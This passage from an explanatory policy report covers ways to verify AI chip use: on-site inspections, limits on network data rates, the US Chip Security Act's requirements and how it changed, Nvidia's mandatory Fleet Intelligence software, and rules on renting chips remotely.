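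Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. They estimate that inspectors could be checking chips' identity numbers within a year and monitoring building exits for chips being removed within two. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to similar monitoring of entrances and exits in their START nuclear arms treaty.

If an agreement required some chips to stop running altogether, verifying this would not require special electronics. The operator could take the chips out of their racks and stack them on a table in view of a camera.

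Inspectors could also help enforce a ban on large training runs while letting companies continue to serve customers. Scher and Thiergart propose using ordinary network equipment to limit how fast data leaves "fixed sets" of perhaps 128 chips, instead of waiting for chips with the limit built in. A set serving customers would send out only about one megabyte a second if each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second at four bytes per token. Exchanging 200 gigabytes of training results at that speed would take more than two days. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code, and Scher and Thiergart think the system could be ready in one to two years. The limit would interfere with services that produce video, and it would be less effective against training methods that exchange less data.

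Inspections take a lot of labour, and Ansari notes that they can't provide continuous monitoring. He rates them "currently deployable", but he cites a framework by Brundage and colleagues whose strictest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sampled hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors are therefore much closer to counting chips than to exposing a well-prepared deception.

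Inspectors also need permission to enter, which a government may refuse even when the technology is simple. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into fewer buildings so there are fewer places to inspect. They advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because a government would be much less willing to admit foreign inspectors there.

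## What have governments and chip makers adopted so far?

By early December 2026, the measures closest to taking effect had all developed from US export controls. They deal with where exported AI chips are and who rents them.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Question it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department's interim rule on remote access | In force since 19 November | Are Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad? |
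| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Announced on 30 November, with no start date | Where are a foreign cloud company's Nvidia chips? |
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the final defence bill on 3 December, but not yet law | Has anyone diverted exported chips to a forbidden country? |
| Remote-access provisions of the AI Overwatch Act | Cleared for the same bill, but not yet law | Are Chinese AI companies using advanced chips in other countries? |

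### How the Chip Security Act reached the defence bill

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties. Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a matching bill, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the Act. The sponsors wanted exporters to check that advanced chips stayed where the US government had allowed them to go.

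The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* lists the official result as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The week before, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

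Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported in July that the Senate's version would include it. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill on 14 July because of the cost and the military action against Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206.

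*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) connects the final push to a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced accusations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put the Chip Security Act and two related bills into the final defence package. People familiar with the negotiations told Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland that the bills had changed very little. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and President Trump had to sign it. As of early December, there was no public sign of a final text, final vote or signature.

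The package could still have changed, but the bills were still in it after the stage when the White House usually asks for final changes. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

### What Huizenga's June 2026 version would require

The most detailed version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June to the House's defence bill. The final law may differ.

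The amendment covers AI chips designed or marketed for data centres, and computers that contain them, if they fall into certain export-control categories. It exempts ordinary processors, network-switch chips, and gaming chips not designed or marketed for data centres, even though some buyers use these gaming chips for AI.

Within a year of the law taking effect, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". This means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. Commerce could accept any of these methods:

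- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- regular attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company that has its headquarters in the US or that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks in which the chip answers a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- other methods that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

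An attestation in this list is a declaration by a company, not a cryptographic statement generated by a chip as in earlier sections. A US company that used this option would have to continuously control the chips' operation, repair and disposal. It could comply by posting guards and keeping a list of serial numbers, without changing the chips.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a declaration from an American cloud company in Ireland but demand location checks from a new reseller in Malaysia. It could not use the Act to require changes to a chip's physical hardware for location checks. The duties fall on companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, not on factories that only make them.

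If Trump signed a law with these deadlines on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible methods by late July 2027. It would have to issue draft rules by late September and final rules by the end of that year. It would have until the end of 2028 to assess whether to strengthen the checks, and until roughly the end of 2030 to require any stronger ones. The rules would cover chips already abroad only if they were moved to another country or transferred to someone else.

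The one-year deadline is realistic because the basic requirement relies on techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. This rules out waiting for a new chip design, but it also means the first checks could not be much better than those available in 2026.

### How the bill changed

The bill Huizenga introduced, *Chip Security Act* (2025), was shorter and stricter. A July redraft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), added audits, company certifications and a clause about kill switches.

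| Subject | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification for every covered chip | Any accepted method that can reveal illegal diversion |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information that a chip has moved, changed users or suffered tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country |
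| Shutdown features | Commerce must study ways to change how smuggled chips function | Nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts where a chip works |
| Checking what chips compute | Commerce must study "workload verification methods" | No mention |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive requirements that unduly burden US competitiveness, if it meets further conditions and gives Congress 30 days' notice |

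Most of these changes reduce the burden on chip companies. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credits industry feedback and technical help from the Trump administration. But this flexibility would leave Commerce to decide how strict the law is. Annual declarations from every buyer and weekly location checks might both satisfy the law, but the declarations would provide much weaker evidence.

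The amended reporting clause could be more demanding than the original, depending on how Commerce uses it. Under the 2025 bill, a company had to report only if it had credible information that something was wrong. The 2026 amendment would let Commerce ask for a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is somewhere permitted. A check can fail this way because a chip's reply to a landmark was slow, which often means only that the message took an indirect route.

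If exporters had a million covered chips abroad and 1% of them still couldn't confirm their location after the time allowed for repairs, Commerce would receive 10,000 reports. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten extra employees, so each would have 1,000 reports to handle as well as writing rules and processing licences.

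### What would it cost, and who would pay?

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that those ten employees would cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. This covers staff and would not pay for much equipment. IAPS estimates that a landmark network alone could cost that much in one year. Chip companies would presumably have to run the network themselves or pay someone else to.

The estimate also puts the cost of the Act's private-sector mandate below $214 million a year, the level above which federal law treats such a cost as large. This figure does little to address companies' worries about expense, because it covers only those that don't need an export licence but would have to give Commerce information on request. Federal budget rules don't count conditions attached to an export licence as mandates, so the figure excludes whatever licensed exporters would spend on the checks themselves.

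Supporters argue that this spending would be small because location checks need only a software update. IAPS's figures support this claim, at least for honest operators. To catch dishonest ones, a regulator would also need investigators and site visits, which are the expensive part.

### Security, privacy and lawful buyers

Nvidia and several trade associations have opposed the Chip Security Act. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for the bill, answers seven of their objections but quotes the opponents only briefly. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Chip companies earn money from a sale even if the chip later ends up with a smuggler, and Trump's adviser David Sacks has accused companies of turning "a blind eye" for this reason. The politicians who back the bill also present it as a way to beat China, and the House committee's chairman,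 Brian Mast, described its purpose as "winning the AI Arms Race".

On security, Nvidia objects to back doors, kill switches and spyware. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", which overstates the clause it relies on. Under that clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require features that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. Commerce therefore could not cite the Act as an order to install one, but the clause doesn't ban anyone from building one. The amendment also leaves Commerce's other powers to enforce export controls unchanged. A foreign buyer who fears a future kill switch would get less protection than the CAIS Action Fund suggests.

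The group has a stronger case when it says that a timed reply doesn't give anyone control over a chip or reveal its work. It also points out that Nvidia already uses signed messages from its chips for other purposes. Additional software could still contain a flaw, and Huizenga's amendment directs Commerce to consider whether stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

Privacy is a more serious weakness in the supporters' case. The CAIS Action Fund says companies would keep the location data and tell the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the 2025 bill and the 2026 amendment allow Commerce to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. Under the amendment, Commerce could demand the necessary information from almost anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips.

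Such a register would help inspectors look for missing chips, but it would also show the US government where other countries' AI infrastructure is. Supporters can argue that stopping smugglers justifies this, but they can't also promise that the data will stay with companies.

The trade associations complain that many data centres keep their chips disconnected from outside networks, so those chips couldn't respond to a landmark server. Audits solve this problem but require letting visitors in. A duty to report could also conflict with foreign privacy and data-storage laws, and the amendment requires Commerce to explain how companies should comply in countries with such laws.

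Two industry groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association, warn that tracking would make American products less competitive. The CAIS Action Fund replies, much as Baker and colleagues do, that better checks would let the US sell more to trustworthy buyers. The argument is reasonable, but the amendment only asks Commerce for any recommendations it has on loosening the controls. A data-centre company in Malaysia, for example, would face the checks from the first year with no guarantee that it could buy more chips.

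### Nvidia makes its own software compulsory

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring software. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, they will have to provide more information about where their Nvidia products are, for use in US government audits.

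Eastland reports that Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The trade associations wanted proof that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale" before any law required it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because companies that oppose deployment can always cite the lack of deployment as a reason not to require it. The fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that location checks in software were "technically feasible to develop", so the company's own position was apparently milder than the group's.

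Nvidia's new policy is good evidence that monitoring exported chips is practical, since the company evidently thinks it can install the software on customers' servers in many countries and that customers will accept it. But finding a chip whose owner is lying is a different task, and it is still largely untested. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will establish locations during the audits. A location entered by the operator would not be enough to catch an owner who lies.

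Nvidia has also left open when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers and what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). The chip generation matters because H100s and other Hopper chips can't use the software's cryptographic attestation.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate Tavenner cites. It is unclear how many of the 100,000 belong to foreign neoclouds. The requirement also appears to leave out foreign companies that buy chips for their own use, so a smuggler might avoid it by setting up a firm that claims to design medicines and rents chips to no one.

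Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Visits could make the software much more useful, because an inspector who compared the serial numbers in the racks with those in the online portal might discover that a server was still reporting chips that had left the building. Nvidia has not disclosed penalties for customers who refuse the visits or the software.

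Nvidia made the announcement a day before Huang was due to meet House committees in private and three days before his public Senate hearing, which suggests that smuggling was not its only concern. Nvidia can also change its own rule more easily than it could change a law. The company is creating a chief compliance officer post that will report to both Huang and the board. Reuters, as cited by Infobae, observed that having this officer and two other new security executives report to Huang could give the chief executive too much power.

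Commerce might eventually accept Fleet Intelligence as one of the methods the Chip Security Act allows. Nvidia would then collect the evidence on whether its own customers had broken the rules, and might lose sales if it found that they had. Landmark servers run by someone else would reduce this conflict of interest.

### Rented chips

A Chinese developer that can rent chips in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle them. The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November, which took effect on 19 November, is meant to prevent such rentals. Eastland describes it as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters that could train advanced AI models.

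The AI Overwatch Act would go further. Its main purpose is to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, who describe a revised draft from November, say it would be permanent. The act also contains provisions against remote use. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House added provisions aimed at Chinese access through overseas data centres.

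Nvidia had been one of the strongest opponents of such limits in Washington, according to a report by The Information cited in The Korea Times. It now says it will apply Commerce's rule worldwide and wants Congress to write it into law. Nvidia has little to lose by agreeing, since the rule is already in force, but its support makes a lobbying campaign against the provisions less likely.

Location checks can't detect rentals, so a cloud company would have to identify its customers and whoever controls them, mostly from company records. If officials wanted to ban only the training of advanced models, someone would also have to judge what each customer was computing. The classifiers and workload certificates described earlier might eventually provide evidence of that, but neither is ready for this use.

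The Megaspeed case also suggests that better evidence is not always enough. The New York Times reported that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months over suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, after the scandal became public.

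The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would pay people who report export control violations. Such informants could reveal what neither software nor company records show. The bill resembles the whistleblower layer that Baker and colleagues recommend, but it is meant to catch exporters and smugglers rather than developers who break AI rules.

### Action outside the United States, and public research

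Beijing has repeatedly denounced the American chip bills as attempts to weaponise trade and technology, according to The Korea Times. Its internet regulator had already questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors less than three months after Huizenga introduced his bill. China would be an unlikely partner for any verification scheme built on the same feature, even if engineers could show the feature was harmless.

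British public bodies have supported research on hardware verification, including the FlexHEG study and the confidential evaluation of GPT-2. Ansari found in April that the EU relies on developers' own figures to apply its threshold for training compute.

Huizenga's amendment would also let the US Commerce Department support research on likely attacks and on ways to trace chips throughout their lives, if it decided that the first location checks needed strengthening. The amendment sets aside no money for this research and is much narrower than IFP's proposed prototype programme, which would aim to verify computing jobs.

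### Where the chips are, and what they do there

The CAIS Action Fund says the Act "verifies where chips are, not what they compute". It would help with what Baker and colleagues call subgoal 2B, finding hidden data centres and scattered chips, but only for chips that leave the United States. It would provide no evidence that a developer had described its training runs correctly, that a model had passed a test, or that a known data centre was running only declared jobs.

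A location check does not show how a buyer uses its chips, even when the sale is legal. According to licensing records published in November, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped deliveries of its H200 chips to China. If Tencent had received its chips, a location check would have confirmed that they were in China, as Commerce had allowed, but not whether Tencent was using them to run a messaging app or to train a model for the army.

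The Act exempts all chips inside the United States, so Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, would not have to report anything. This exemption makes sense for a law against smuggling, but an agreement between rivals would have to cover American data centres as well as Chinese ones.

The 2025 bill ordered Commerce to examine ways of verifying workloads and to report to Congress within a year. Huizenga's 2026 amendment would let Commerce study workload verification as one of the "other" methods of preventing unauthorised use, but would not require it to.
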